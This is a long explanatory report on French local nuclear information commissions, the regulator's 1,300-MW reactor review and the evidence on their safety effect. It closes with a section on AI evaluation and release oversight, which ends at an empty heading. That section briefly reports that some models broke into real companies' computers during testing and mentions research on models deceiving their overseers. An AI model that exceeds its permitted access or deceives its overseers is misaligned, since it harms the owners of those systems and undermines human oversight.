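In June 2023 the Senate voted unanimously for a national cancer register, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale. If the register covers adults throughout France, a future study at Tricastin could count new cancers directly instead of estimating them from hospital stays.

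## Formal opinions on safety decisions

A commission can put the results of a study, or its doubts about someone else's file, into a formal opinion. The 2006 act requires the authorities to consult the commission on any project at its site that goes to a public inquiry, where residents comment on the applicant's file and an independent commissioner then reports to the state. New reactors and dismantling projects need an inquiry, as does the review of any reactor after its 35th year. The regulator and the ministers can choose whether to consult the commission on other projects at the site.

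A commission can also start the exchange itself if its plenary votes to refer a matter to the regulator or the ministers. Its president can take a question about nuclear information to HCTISN, a national forum. The 2006 act gave HCTISN forty seats: four for members of Parliament and six each for the commissions, environmental and health associations, operators, trade unions, qualified persons, and the authorities with their experts. HCTISN can publish opinions and organise discussions, but it has no more power over safety than a commission.

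None of these bodies has to reply to a referral. The act sets no deadline for an answer, and it does not oblige anyone to follow a commission's opinion or explain why they have not. In practice the regulator often responds. At the national conference in December 2025, one of its commissioners counted nearly 140 requests that year and about a hundred appearances at commission meetings (ASNR, 2025). The Environment Code also requires the regulator to send the commission a copy of any formal notice or sanction (quoted in *Le décret scélérat*, Laponche, 2026), but by then the regulator has already made its decision.

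A commission is more likely to get a written reply if it comments through a public consultation. When the regulator consults the public on an important draft decision, it publishes a summary of the comments and of what it did with them. The commissions submitted their largest recent opinion, on twenty ageing reactors, through one of these consultations.

### Six years of meetings about twenty reactors

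EDF's twenty 1,300-megawatt reactors started up between 1985 and 1993 at eight sites, which are covered by seven commissions. From 2026 they reach forty years of operation, the life their designers had assumed for some of the equipment, so the regulator had to decide on what conditions they could run for another ten years. It first made a joint decision for all the reactors, and the reactor-by-reactor stage runs from 2026 to 2035.

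The public inquiry comes in the second stage, after each reactor's ten-yearly outage, and covers EDF's report on that reactor. By then EDF has already done the most important work. The law therefore did not require the regulator to consult any commission on the joint decision, which fixed most of the programme, but the institutions chose to give the commissions a say in that decision.

The regulator chose to consult the public on the aims of the review in October and November 2019, and met ANCCLI and some large associations. IRSN, the regulator and ANCCLI then organised a "technical dialogue", four days of meetings between December 2022 and October 2023, similar to the earlier meetings on the 900-megawatt reactors. About sixty people from the commissions, associations and independent expert groups attended, along with EDF engineers. In an explanatory booklet, ASNR (2025) counts around 250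 questions, including some on the double-walled reactor buildings and on the effects of climate change.

These meetings were well timed because IRSN was still writing its advice. According to ASNR, IRSN produced 40 opinions on the review between 2019 and 2024, with nearly 160 experts and researchers involved at the busiest point. ASNR says that IRSN took the participants' concerns into account. It does not list which questions changed which opinion, so outsiders cannot tell how much the dialogue achieved, though the claim may well be true.

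HCTISN then ran a national consultation from January to September 2024, with eight public meetings, five webinars, three workshops and a website that published full answers to people's questions. No law required this either. HCTISN had created the format in 2018 for the 900-megawatt reactors, because its members considered it essential to consult the public before those reactors passed forty years of operation (HCTISN, 2019).

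ASNR consulted on its draft decision from 16 May to 15 June 2025. *4e réexamen périodique des réacteurs de 1300 MWe d'EDF* (2025), ASNR's published summary, counts 122 contributions, of which 100 were favourable, 14 unfavourable and 8 took no position. Nearly two-thirds of the favourable ones were based on energy or industrial policy, which is outside the regulator's remit. Golfech's is the only local commission that ASNR names among the contributors. The other commissions relied, at least in part, on the opinion of their national association.

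### ANCCLI's thirteen pages

ANCCLI (2025) drew up its opinion with the members of its board during that month, and complained that a month was far too short. (It had been late with its previous one, on the fifth review of the 900-megawatt reactors, which reached the regulator on 15 November 2024, four days after that consultation had closed. The regulator summarised it anyway.)

Its most interesting question was about accident probabilities. EDF calculates these by estimating how often a fault such as a burst pipe occurs, and then the chance that each safety system in turn fails to deal with it. For accidents that start inside the plant, EDF calculated a core melt frequency of 2.6 in a million per reactor per year for the older type of 1,300-megawatt reactor and 2.8 in a million for the newer type. For the twenty reactors together, that is about one chance in 1,800 over ten years. ANCCLI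 compared these figures with one in a million for the EPR, the newer design at Flamanville, and concluded that the older reactors were nearly three times as risky. But according to ASNR, one in a million is the EPR's target, so ANCCLI was comparing calculated results with a target.

A second level of calculation follows the accident beyond the core melt to estimate how often radioactive material would escape. ANCCLI found much larger gaps at this level. For flooding inside the plant, the two types of reactor differed by a factor of 100 in the estimated frequency of both large early releases and molten fuel piercing the concrete base. For earthquakes, Flamanville's two older reactors and those at Penly differed by a factor of 1,000 for large early releases and 100 for molten fuel piercing the base.

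ANCCLI was right to ask for an explanation of the gap between the two reactors' figures. An earthquake might be more likely at one site, in which case the gap is real and nobody has made a mistake. If different equipment explains the gap, the worse reactor could perhaps be upgraded to match the better one. Or EDF may have made different assumptions in the two studies, and then the figures would not be worth comparing. ANCCLI could see the problem from two sets of published results, without any confidential documents.

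It also pointed out that the draft report gave no margins of error and that EDF had calculated the probabilities as if all the planned work were complete. Some of that work will be done about six years after each reactor's ten-yearly outage (ANCCLI says at least six years, ASNR says at most six). Until then, the real risk will be higher than the published figure.

Most of the other requests concerned work that the regulator's own experts had already called for. For example, EDF used to write an ageing analysis for any component whose estimated fatigue damage was above 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that cracks may begin. It had raised the threshold to 1. ASNR's experts considered that this weakened EDF's control of ageing, and ASNR planned to send EDF a letter. ANCCLI asked why such an important subject did not justify a binding requirement.

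Another example is Paluel, in Normandy, whose first reactor was due to begin its outage in January 2026. IRSN had recommended that EDF use the outage to measure the wear of the guides that keep the structures inside the vessel aligned. EDF planned only to film the guides during the outage and to measure the wear in 2032. ANCCLI could not find IRSN's recommendation in the draft decision or among the requests ASNR had announced.

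In both cases ANCCLI compared the expert advice with the draft decision and noted which points had been dropped or moved to a letter. This work requires patience more than laboratory equipment, so a volunteer body can do it well.

### What the regulator did with the requests

The regulator, ASNR, signed its final decision, *Décision no 2025-DC-016* (2025), on 1 July 2025, sixteen days after the consultation closed, and the summary of comments has the same date. Together, the two documents allow a fairly complete account of what happened to ANCCLI's main requests.

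| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Keep the commissions informed of progress | Adopted: EDF must send its yearly progress report to each commission concerned |
| List which work comes in the first phase and which in the second, reactor by reactor | Partly adopted: ASNR listed the main work by topic |
| Set out the remaining safety gap with the EPR for each reactor | Partly adopted: EDF wrote a general summary of the differences, at ASNR's request |
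| Move the extra cooling system for the spent fuel pool into the first phase | Refused, with reasons |
| Make EDF's promises on ageing, extreme heat and burst pipes binding | Refused, with reasons |
| Make a better filter for the reactor building's emergency vent binding | Refused: ASNR had already asked EDF to develop one, with a timetable due by the end of 2026 |
| Bring forward a 2027 deadline on reducing water use and discharges | Refused: ASNR considered the work too extensive |
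| Give the public longer to comment | Noted for future consultations |
| Explain the factors of 100 and 1,000 | No answer in the summary |
| Give margins of error for the probabilities | No answer in the summary |
| Measure the wear of the guides at Paluel during the 2026 outage | No answer in the summary, and no such requirement among those on ageing |

The only request that ASNR adopted in full was for EDF to send its yearly report to the commissions. This is a modest change, because EDF already had to make the report public. Receiving it directly still helps part-time advisers, and it gives a commission something to discuss before the inquiry on its own reactor. EDF must also state in the report whether its contractors can finish the work on time.

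The refusals are more informative. On the fuel pool, ASNR explained that a new system for adding water would come first because operators would need it first in an accident. It also accepted EDF's argument that crews and suppliers could not do all the work well in one outage. These are proper engineering reasons that ANCCLI could later check against the project's timetable.

ASNR's answer on binding requirements is weaker. It said it reserves these for the most important modifications and the studies that shape the rest, and that EDF had already committed to most of what ANCCLI listed. If EDF misses a deadline in a binding requirement, ASNR can issue a formal notice and then a fine, but it would normally have to turn a commitment into a requirement before it could do the same. ASNR can still impose such requirements when it examines each reactor, so ANCCLI's requests could succeed at that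 stage.

ASNR's silence on the probabilities is harder to excuse. In its summary, ASNR repeated EDF's favourable figures for core melt but left out ANCCLI's question about the large differences elsewhere in the same studies. The summary also left several of ANCCLI's other questions unanswered, including one about site visits that had found rooms at some plants noticeably different from those in the reference reactor EDF used for its flooding studies.

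ASNR says that most of the comments repeated points from the earlier meetings, which it had already taken into account in the draft. If so, comparing the draft with the final text understates the commissions' influence. A fairer test would look for signs of the 250 questions from 2022 and 2023 in IRSN's later opinions, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

Comments made at an earlier stage of a review may have more effect. Several contributors commenting on the aims of the fifth review of the 900-megawatt reactors asked for compliance with the common reference levels of WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators. The French regulator, ASN, responded by adding a request that EDF check this, according to its *Synthèse des observations sur le dossier d'EDF et le projet de position*. EDF had not yet done the studies, so the addition caused little disruption.

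### The opinion on the merger

The method that ANCCLI used in 2025 depended on opinions that IRSN had written as an institute separate from the regulator. ANCCLI had tried to influence the bill that merged the two. According to the Sénat, the government tabled the bill in December 2023, after deputies had rejected a first attempt earlier that year. In January 2024, ANCCLI issued an opinion on the bill with seven recommendations and four draft amendments.

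ANCCLI called the project rushed. It objected mainly that the bill left public dialogue to the new authority's internal rules, which the authority could write and change "behind closed doors". The bill did not mention the commissions, although they had more than 3,000 volunteers. ANCCLI wanted the law itself to guarantee full publication of inspection letters and expert reports, access to the expert advice before any consultation, and continued technical dialogues. It also asked for a transparency commission, linked to Parliament's office for science and technology, to examine the internal rules.

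ANCCLI also proposed that nine commissioners lead the authority instead of five, and that each standing group of experts advising it include at least two members from the local commissions or ANCCLI. For high-stakes decisions, ANCCLI wanted the commissions to have at least three months to respond.

The authority, ASNR, still has five commissioners and publishes its expert opinions under its internal rules. The consultation on the high-stakes decision about the 1,300-megawatt reactors lasted one month. A later consultation on a narrower matter, the contents of safety reports, ran from 3 to 23 October 2025, according to ASNR's *Synthèse de la consultation du public*. That is the shortest period the law allows for such a rule.

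Most of the dialogue nevertheless continued. Commission members observed the final meeting of the expert group on the 1,300-megawatt reactors, and ANCCLI thanked the regulator for this. Other members have observed inspections. A technical dialogue on Cigéo, the planned deep repository for radioactive waste in eastern France, involved about forty people over three years and continued after the merger. ASNR then consulted interested groups on its draft opinion about the repository before adopting the final version in November 2025.

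The new authority also asked HCTISN to help write a plan for its dialogue with the public, and the working group includes the commissions and ANCCLI. At the December 2025 conference, HCTISN's president, Christine Noiville, said that many people had seen the merger law as a threat to public information and that HCTISN had shared their fears. She welcomed the request as a sign that the authority wanted to improve. ANCCLI's president, whose association had predicted a loss of vigilance, described a climate of trust.

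These are encouraging remarks, though the regulator was co-hosting the event and the merger was less than a year old. An audience member asked for an independent report on the merger after two years. ASNR's president mentioned a report on its first year that ASNR had written itself. According to the Assemblée nationale, Parliament had also asked for two reports by July 2025, one on the authority's future resources and one on how the reform had gone, and ASNR wrote both.

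ANCCLI's advice therefore did not change the law, though its worst fears about practice have not come true so far. But the present arrangements depend on the goodwill of the current commissioners, and their successors could drop the technical dialogues without asking Parliament.

### New reactors and faster procedures

The next large test will be the construction of new reactors. On 2 December 2026, industry leaders went before the Assemblée nationale to defend a plan for six EPR2s, a revised version of the EPR. *Stratégique pour le pays*, a report by the parliamentary channel LCP, gives 2038 to 2043 as the target for the six, with EDF's final investment decision due within days. The sites are Penly, Gravelines and Bugey, near Lyon. According to a 2025 list by the pro-nuclear association Voix du Nucléaire, each has had a national public debate, a separate procedure that comes before the application.

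The commissions have a stronger position on new reactors than they had on the older ones, because a new reactor needs a public inquiry and the authorities must therefore consult them. They will have to deal with very large files in a short time. HCTISN and ANCCLI arranged a webinar on the Penly and Gravelines projects for January 2026 to help them prepare. At the December 2025 conference, one participant hoped that the Penly inquiry would not coincide with the municipal elections.

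In October 2026 the regulator, ASNR, invited bids from independent firms to review EDF's environmental impact study for the two reactors at Gravelines, as reported in La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026). If ASNR publishes the result before the inquiry, the local commission will have an outside assessment that it could hardly have afforded, though ASNR will have chosen the questions.

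Meanwhile the government is trying to speed up the procedures. From 12 June to 12 July 2026 it consulted the public on a draft decree, which it presented as helping small modular reactors. Bernard Laponche, a physicist and long-standing critic of French nuclear policy, points out that the text applies to every basic nuclear installation. Applicants must now justify that their radioactive waste is compatible with the national management plan. Under the draft, they would instead describe how they will comply with the plan. Laponche objects to the removal of the word "justify". The draft also requires a study of where the waste would go and whether there is room for it, so a commission would still have something to check.

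The draft's other, more serious change would give residents and associations six months instead of two years to challenge the authorisation of a nuclear installation in court. Most commissions could not bring such a case themselves, but the associations that sit on them can. A commission that holds only the two compulsory plenary meetings a year might have just one meeting to discuss a decision before the deadline.

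Two bills are also under consideration. One, tabled by members of the Sénat, would let companies begin preparatory work before they have their authorisation and would shorten the time it takes to launch a public inquiry. Its sponsors say it leaves safety standards and public participation intact. The other is a government bill on the nuclear sector. The government has published the opinion of its legal adviser, the Conseil d'État, *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions*.

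It is unclear whether the government's bill would change the commissions' rights directly. Their right to be consulted is in an act of Parliament, so the draft decree cannot remove it, but a bill could. Laponche does not list a loss of these rights among the harms he expects from the reforms, but he does expect smaller public inquiries and says the one on Cigéo has already shown the trend. Smaller inquiries would affect the commissions too, because the duty to consult them applies only to projects that go to an inquiry.

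## Whether the commissions make nuclear sites safer

Most of the successes described so far come from accounts by the commissions or their partners. A stricter test is to ask who found the most serious safety problems to emerge in French plants since 2014.

### Who found the worst problems

Pierre-Franck Chevet, then president of the regulator ASN, discussed three of these problems under oath in February 2018, in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires* (2018). One was excess carbon, which makes steel more brittle. Parts of the vessel for the new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, contained 0.3% carbon, above the industrial code's limit of 0.22%. Twelve running reactors had components with the same fault, and ASN had about a dozen reactors shut down within three months for checks. Chevet said the excess came to light partly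 because of ASN's requests to EDF.

ASN had also asked for a quality audit of the Creusot Forge factory. Areva and EDF carried it out under ASN's supervision and found manufacturing files that appeared to be falsified. By 2018 Areva was checking every page of the factory's files, which went back more than fifty years.

The third problem was in the welds of the pipes that carry steam to the turbine at Flamanville's new reactor. The safety case assumed that these pipes could not break, which was valid only if the pipes met the highest quality standards. Nobody had passed some of those standards on to the suppliers. The problem was known in-house in 2015, but ASN did not learn of it until the end of 2016. ASN inspected the site in February 2017, and the defects made the national news a year later, on the day Chevet testified.

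EDF found the fourth problem, stress corrosion cracking, in late 2021. Ultrasonic checks during a ten-yearly review at Civaux, in western France, revealed cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. EDF then shut down other reactors of the same design to look for more.

No commission seems to have played a part in any of these discoveries. Chevet was describing his own institution's work and may have left others out, but it is hard to see what a commission could have contributed. Nobody can detect carbon in steel without laboratory tests, or a false certificate without the factory's records. Creusot Forge is a steelworks, not a nuclear installation, so no commission covers it. Even the regulator, with its inspectors and legal powers, missed the false files for decades.

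The test is therefore hard, and the commissions can fail it and still be useful, but they cannot replace people who test metal and audit suppliers. The case of the welds comes closest to a missed opportunity. Chevet said that ASN's report on the 2017 inspection was public, so the Flamanville commission could have read about the problem a year before it became news.

### Answers, inspections and memory

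The best documented physical change is at Gravelines. Baudé and colleagues report that the commission, whose members thought about the harbour as well as the reactors, asked about an oil spill, and that this led EDF to protect the plant's water intake with floating booms in 2004. This is probably the clearest case of a commission closing a safety gap that the official bodies had not considered, although Baudé and colleagues don't include EDF's account.

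Commissions have also put long lists of technical questions on record. In 2006 the Gravelines commission submitted 59 questions to the operator and the regulator during the public inquiry into the use of MOX, a fuel that contains plutonium. In 2025 a working group of the Blayais commission chose topics for its opinion on reactor 1's fourth ten-yearly review, including the vessel, the containment building and obsolete equipment. EDF's experts then presented each topic and discussed it with the group, according to the commission's newsletter, *Lettre info #21* (CLIN du Blayais, 2025).

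Members of some commissions told Baudé and colleagues that operators and regulators too often ignored their letters, and listened only after a fire or flood or when a commission protested forcefully. The interviews took place before 2009, and the regulator has since become much more willing to meet the commissions.

No documented case shows the regulator ordering an inspection because a commission asked for one. At Blayais, the building that holds reactor 2's spent fuel lost its containment on 29 October 2025, and the regulator inspected the site two days later. The commission's agenda for 27 November listed the inspectors' letter under "other business", according to CLIN du Blayais' *Assemblée générale de la Commission Locale d'Information Nucléaire du Blayais* (2025). Four weeks is quick for a volunteer body, but the urgent work was over by then.

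Commission members attend some inspections. In June 2025, several from Blayais observed three days of a week-long inspection of maintenance, safety management, operations and modifications. Their presence may make everyone a little more careful, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Baudé and colleagues also credit local people with preserving knowledge about a site across generations. This is plausible, since at Fessenheim the same physicists returned for three successive reviews and could compare what EDF told them each time. But only a few people had this knowledge, and one of them, the physicist Raymond Sené, died in 2025.

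### More reports, but not fewer incidents

The only statistical evidence comes from *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017), which compares the commissions' budgets with the safety events that power stations reported between 2008 and 2015.

The main difficulty in measuring whether the commissions make plants safer is that operators report their own events. Suppose 100 reportable events happen at a plant in a year and its managers report 80. If a more active commission persuades them to report 88, the official count rises by 10% although the plant is just as safe. If the managers also prevent ten events and report 88% of the remaining 90, the count is about 79, almost the same as before, even though the plant is safer and its managers report a larger share of events.

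*Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, an early version of the economists' work by Bizet, found that operators reported significantly fewer incidents when commissions had larger budgets. Bizet acknowledged that the drop could reflect both greater transparency and greater safety efforts. The 2017 version, by Bizet and colleagues, found the opposite. An extra €2,000 in a commission's yearly budget was associated with about 1% more reported events, and there was no significant increase in care for safety.

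The published article, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2022), uses records of safety, radiation and environmental events since 1978. It keeps the later conclusion that local monitoring makes operators significantly more likely to comply with the reporting rules but has little or no direct effect on safety.

The reporting effect is worth having because a regulator that hears about more minor faults is more likely to spot a pattern. Better reporting may therefore improve safety later, in ways the study could not easily capture. In 2018 Chevet named EDF's handling of anomalies, including how it detected and declared them, as one of ASN's main concerns. The effect would also be cheap, since doubling the €20,000 a year that the average commission had in 2011 would be associated with about 10% more reports, if the relationship holds that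 far.

A budget is a rough measure of scrutiny, however, because a commission can spend the money on a newsletter rather than an expert. Budgets may also rise after an incident frightens the local council. Bizet argued that operators' reporting habits would not affect sudden changes in the budgets, which come largely from the departments. This argument is reasonable for minor events but less so for a serious, widely known one.

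### What commission members learn about incidents

A plant can report more incidents without telling its commission much about them. In *The role of the public in the French nuclear sector*, Kerveillant (2018) summarises her doctoral study of the three commissions in Nord-Cotentin, the part of Normandy that contains La Hague and Flamanville. She spent three years attending meetings and site visits, reading archives, listening to recordings of general meetings, and interviewing commission members, operators and staff of ASN and IRSN. IRSN helped fund the work.

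Kerveillant found that these commissions had become capable investigators. Their members included leading scientists from the start, and many other members had worked at the nuclear sites. Retired residents and site employees learned over the years to read hundreds of reports. After the Fukushima accident, several members travelled to Japan and then published a white paper with questions for the French operator and the state.

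Kerveillant also followed three incidents from the operator's first summary to the discussion in the commission. In each case the operator's account left out a major fact. Commissions and operators investigated technical faults together in some detail, but operators tended to avoid questions about management and organisation, and those inquiries came to nothing. She attributes this partly to internal censorship. Three incidents at one operator are a small sample, but the finding is worrying because organisational failings, such as a supplier never receiving the quality requirements, were behind some of the worst problems of the past decade.

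Safety inspectors also had doubts about the commissions. Several told Kerveillant that ASN and IRSN had enough expertise between them and did not need a third expert. Some felt that if a commission found something important, it would mean the inspectors had not done their job. Most accepted that the law required them to involve the commissions but were not convinced it was worthwhile. ASN and IRSN have since merged, which weakens the argument against a third expert because there is now only one official body.

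Kerveillant concludes that well-organised public participation can make dangerous industries safer by picking up weak signals and keeping professionals from becoming insular. Her evidence supports the point about weak signals, since members did ask good questions. But she did not measure safety, and the inspectors' attitudes suggest that these questions were often not followed up.

Other academic work is more about the commissions' place in the system than their results. *Role of "Commission Locale d'Information" in France* (Sugawara and Shiroyama, 2010) draws on interviews in France and describes the commissions as a channel of communication between operators and residents, and between the national regulator and local governments. It does not list finding faults among their roles. The European study by Baudé and colleagues used cases that the commissions had prepared to illustrate their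 role, so failures were unlikely to feature. *The territoriality of information dissemination policies for nuclear power plants* (Erne-Heintz, Maire and Debombourg, 2026), presented at a seminar in Strasbourg, studies how commissions define issues and spread information. The researchers have published its aim but no results.

### Whether residents know the commission exists

A commission might still reassure residents or prepare them for an accident, but only if they know it exists. In late 2018 the polling company Kantar interviewed a national sample face to face for the regulator, including people who lived close to nuclear sites. The counts below come from ASN's *Les besoins d'information locale sur le nucléaire* (2019). The last group includes journalists, local politicians, activists, doctors and teachers.

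| Group | People interviewed | Had heard of the commissions | Knew at least roughly what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sample | 2,065 | 241 (12%) | 63 (3%) |
| Residents within 10 km | 396 | 107 (27%) | 48 (12%) |
| Residents at 11–20 km | 220 | 25 (11%) | 14 (6%) |
| Informed public | 301 | 117 (39%) | 74 (25%) |

About one in eight nearby residents knew what a commission was for, after nearly four decades of official support. Only 9% of these residents had received information from a commission's documents, and 5% from its public meetings.

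Kantar also asked the nearby residents how well various bodies informed them about the plant. For the commissions, 22% answered "well", 54% "badly" and the rest had no opinion. But only 27% had heard of the commissions beforehand, so at least nearly half of the sample rated a body they did not know. Their answers probably reflect a general mood. The regulator also scored 22%, and the mayor, who came first, scored only 32%.

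The share of nearby residents who felt informed about what to do in an accident fell from 66% in 2017 to 45% in 2023, according to ASN's *Les besoins d'information des riverains d'INB* (2024). The polling company Verian held open-ended interviews to find out why. Residents knew little about their plant, but this did not frustrate them and they did not look for more information. Some avoided thinking about the risk so as not to live in constant anxiety, and many found the various nuclear bodies confusing. They wanted short, repeated instructions from their town hall and some reassurance that the plant was safe.

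The Blayais commission asked similar questions in an online survey in the summer of 2025. Of 220 respondents, 57% knew of the commission and 49% were dissatisfied with its information, according to CLIN du Blayais' *Lettre info #22* (2026). In the same survey, 39% trusted the commission, 40% trusted EDF and 50% trusted the regulator. The commission acknowledged that the sample might not be representative. It had advertised the survey in its own newsletter, so the 57% awareness figure is almost certainly too high.

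Florion Guillaud, a commission member, told the newsletter that people wrongly associate the commission with EDF or the state, or think it campaigns for a cause. He also said that people stop noticing a plant that has run for years without a notable accident. Two-thirds of the respondents said they would give time to information meetings, but hardly anyone came to the commission's workshops on a major accident.

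Low public awareness is a problem for a body that is supposed to represent residents. It matters less for scrutiny, because a commission can put pressure on an operator even if few local people have heard of it. Some of the most useful work, such as the questions about the harbour at Gravelines, needed only a few attentive members.

### Vigilance or acceptance

Supporters and critics of the commissions agree on many of these facts but disagree about what the commissions are for.

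Supporters see the commissions as a form of citizen vigilance. Officials divide oversight of a nuclear site into subjects, each with its own rules and specialists, and a risk that falls between two subjects may be nobody's responsibility. Residents do not use these divisions, so they ask about an oil tanker next to a reactor, or about the combined discharges of four plants on one river. They can keep asking for decades and do not need to agree among themselves. Baudé and colleagues report that associations have sometimes obtained information through a commission after their own request was refused. ASN also considered that commissions that work well contribute to safety. On this view, the commissions' lack of binding powers is tolerable, even useful, because members can question a decision without becoming responsible for it.

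Critics, including many anti-nuclear groups, think that the commissions absorb protest and help the industry win acceptance. The sociologist Sezin Topçu makes a related argument in *La France nucléaire* (2013), that the French state and industry learned to govern their critics, partly through openness and participation. The first commission, at Fessenheim, fits this account because it began work after the reactor had started. Reading a commission's files and attending its meetings takes up time that opponents might have used for lawsuits or demonstrations. Their presence also lets the institutions describe the system as pluralist, whatever the opponents said in the meetings.

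Some official language supports the critics. Carole Guère, the vice-president of the Gironde departmental council responsible for risk management, told the Blayais newsletter in 2025 that the first task was to "inform and reassure". In its roadmap for dialogue with society, ASNR (2026) gives three purposes: to guide its work, to build its decisions and to establish its authority. The commissions also do a good deal of work that has little to do with questioning operators, such as the useful service of handing out iodine tablets. A speaker told the national conference in December 2025 that the local commission near Cadarache, a research site in Provence, had given residents 1,303 boxes in one campaign (ASNR published the proceedings).

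Kerveillant's findings further support the critics. Some Nord-Cotentin members told her that debate had become harder and less enthusiastic as the law made the commissions more formal. She also saw a conflict of interest in the departmental councils running the commissions while receiving money from the nuclear industry.

One weakness in the critics' account is that the commissions cannot have persuaded many residents to accept nuclear power if only one nearby resident in eight knows what a commission does. National support for nuclear power reached a record 46% in 2022, according to ASN's *La perception par les Français du nucléaire et de son contrôle* (2023), though most of the public had never heard of the commissions. Any absorbing effect must work on the activists and local politicians who take part, but there are counterexamples among them too. The association ACRO has monitored radioactivity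 in western France since the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Its president told the Assemblée nationale that it also sits on the region's commissions, and it has continued its own measurements. GSIEN's founders had called for a halt to the nuclear programme, and they criticised EDF's files while under contract to a commission.

The 2005 public debate on France's first EPR fits both accounts. Many associations walked out because defence and industrial secrecy kept documents from them, and the commissions' national association helped the organisers look for ways to let associations follow the project while respecting confidentiality. A supporter of the commissions would say it was trying to get the project's critics access to files they could not otherwise see, while a critic of the commissions would say it was trying to rescue an official process that its opponents had deliberately discredited.

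### Evidence that could settle it

Operators can hardly hide some events, such as automatic reactor shutdowns. If an active commission makes a plant safer, these events should become rarer when the commission gains money or staff. If it only makes the operator more candid, automatic shutdowns should stay as frequent while reports of minor faults increase. The economists' finding of little or no direct effect on safety suggests the second explanation.

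Testing the claim that commissions absorb protest would require different data. A researcher could follow associations that accepted a seat and similar ones that refused, and count their lawsuits, protests and critical publications before and after that decision. It would also help to know how commissions spend extra money. Guillaud wants more money for the Blayais commission so that professionals can improve its communication. If most commissions chose this over ordering studies, the critics would have a stronger case.

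A public register of the commissions' written questions would be the cheapest improvement. It could list each question's date, the reply, any change that followed, and whether the regulator was already working on the problem. Without that last entry, nobody can tell whether a commission's question led to the change, which is the difficulty with both the Blayais transformers and the concrete base at Fessenheim.

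Nobody seems to have done the ideal study, which would compare similar sites with and without an active commission. Bizet and colleagues compared larger and smaller budgets, which is useful but not the same test. Almost no sites without a commission are now left to study. According to ASN's report for 2017, the only civil nuclear site without one was an Ionisos facility at Dagneux, near Lyon, which is not comparable to a power station.

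Researchers can sometimes get around this by finding differences in oversight that the plants did not cause. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found more incidents at American nuclear plants that were farther from the regulator's regional office. French departmental budgets might offer something similar. If a council cuts its commission's funding because of its general finances, and not because of how the plant is run, a later change in the plant's reporting would be some evidence of the commission's effect.

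Poland may provide another comparison. ANCCLI's president, Jean-Claude Delalonde, told the 2025 conference that Polish law now provides for bodies similar to the French commissions, ahead of the country's first nuclear power stations. The Polish bodies could begin work before their plants start up, which Fessenheim's commission did not.

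## How AI models are evaluated and who sees the results

The French commissions work alongside a regulator that can order an operator to comply, but AI testing has no settled equivalent of that regulator. In most countries, the company that builds a model decides whether to release it, and outsiders can usually check its tests only with its permission. Governments began to ask for more in 2026, after several models broke into real companies' computers during testing.

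### Who does the testing

A developer's own tests can be extensive. In February 2025 Anthropic began testing its Claude models' hacking ability with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. It has since added harder benchmarks that measure whether a model can find new software flaws, and uses test environments built by outside firms, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Developers usually publish selected results in a "system card" when they release a model.

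The best-known outside evaluators are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office.

The table pairs these bodies with the French ones. The pairing is an inference, since neither field uses the other's categories.

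| Role at a French nuclear site | Nearest equivalent in AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operator, which writes the first safety analysis | The developer |
| IRSN, the public expert body until 2025 | Government AI safety institutes, which test mostly with the developer's consent |
| Experts hired by a commission, such as GSIEN | None. METR does similar work, but the developer invites it |
| Regulator | In the European Union, the AI Office, with narrower powers. In the United States, no single body |
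| Inspectors who can enter as of right | None. The AI Office can demand access to a model |
| HCTISN, the national forum | In part, the advisory forum created by the EU's AI Act |
| Local commission | None |

Anthropic has given evaluators more access than any other AI developer has. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its criteria for evaluators, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

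Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR can still do good work at Anthropic, but only as long as Anthropic allows it.

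### Who can refuse a release

No American statute yet requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

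The government may already have more control in practice than the accord suggests. The administration has a framework for reviewing advanced models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has access to it. If Conner is right, officials in Washington can hold back a model without anyone outside being able to check their reasons.

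Congress is considering open rules. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, three more bills were under consideration. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which they say would formalise what the administration already does. A White House body, the SI Force, has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

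In the European Union, a developer needs no permission to launch a general-purpose model, but the Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. China comes closest to nuclear regulation. Under rules in force since 2023, developers must pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, although the assessment covers political content as much as accidents.

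### What developers must disclose

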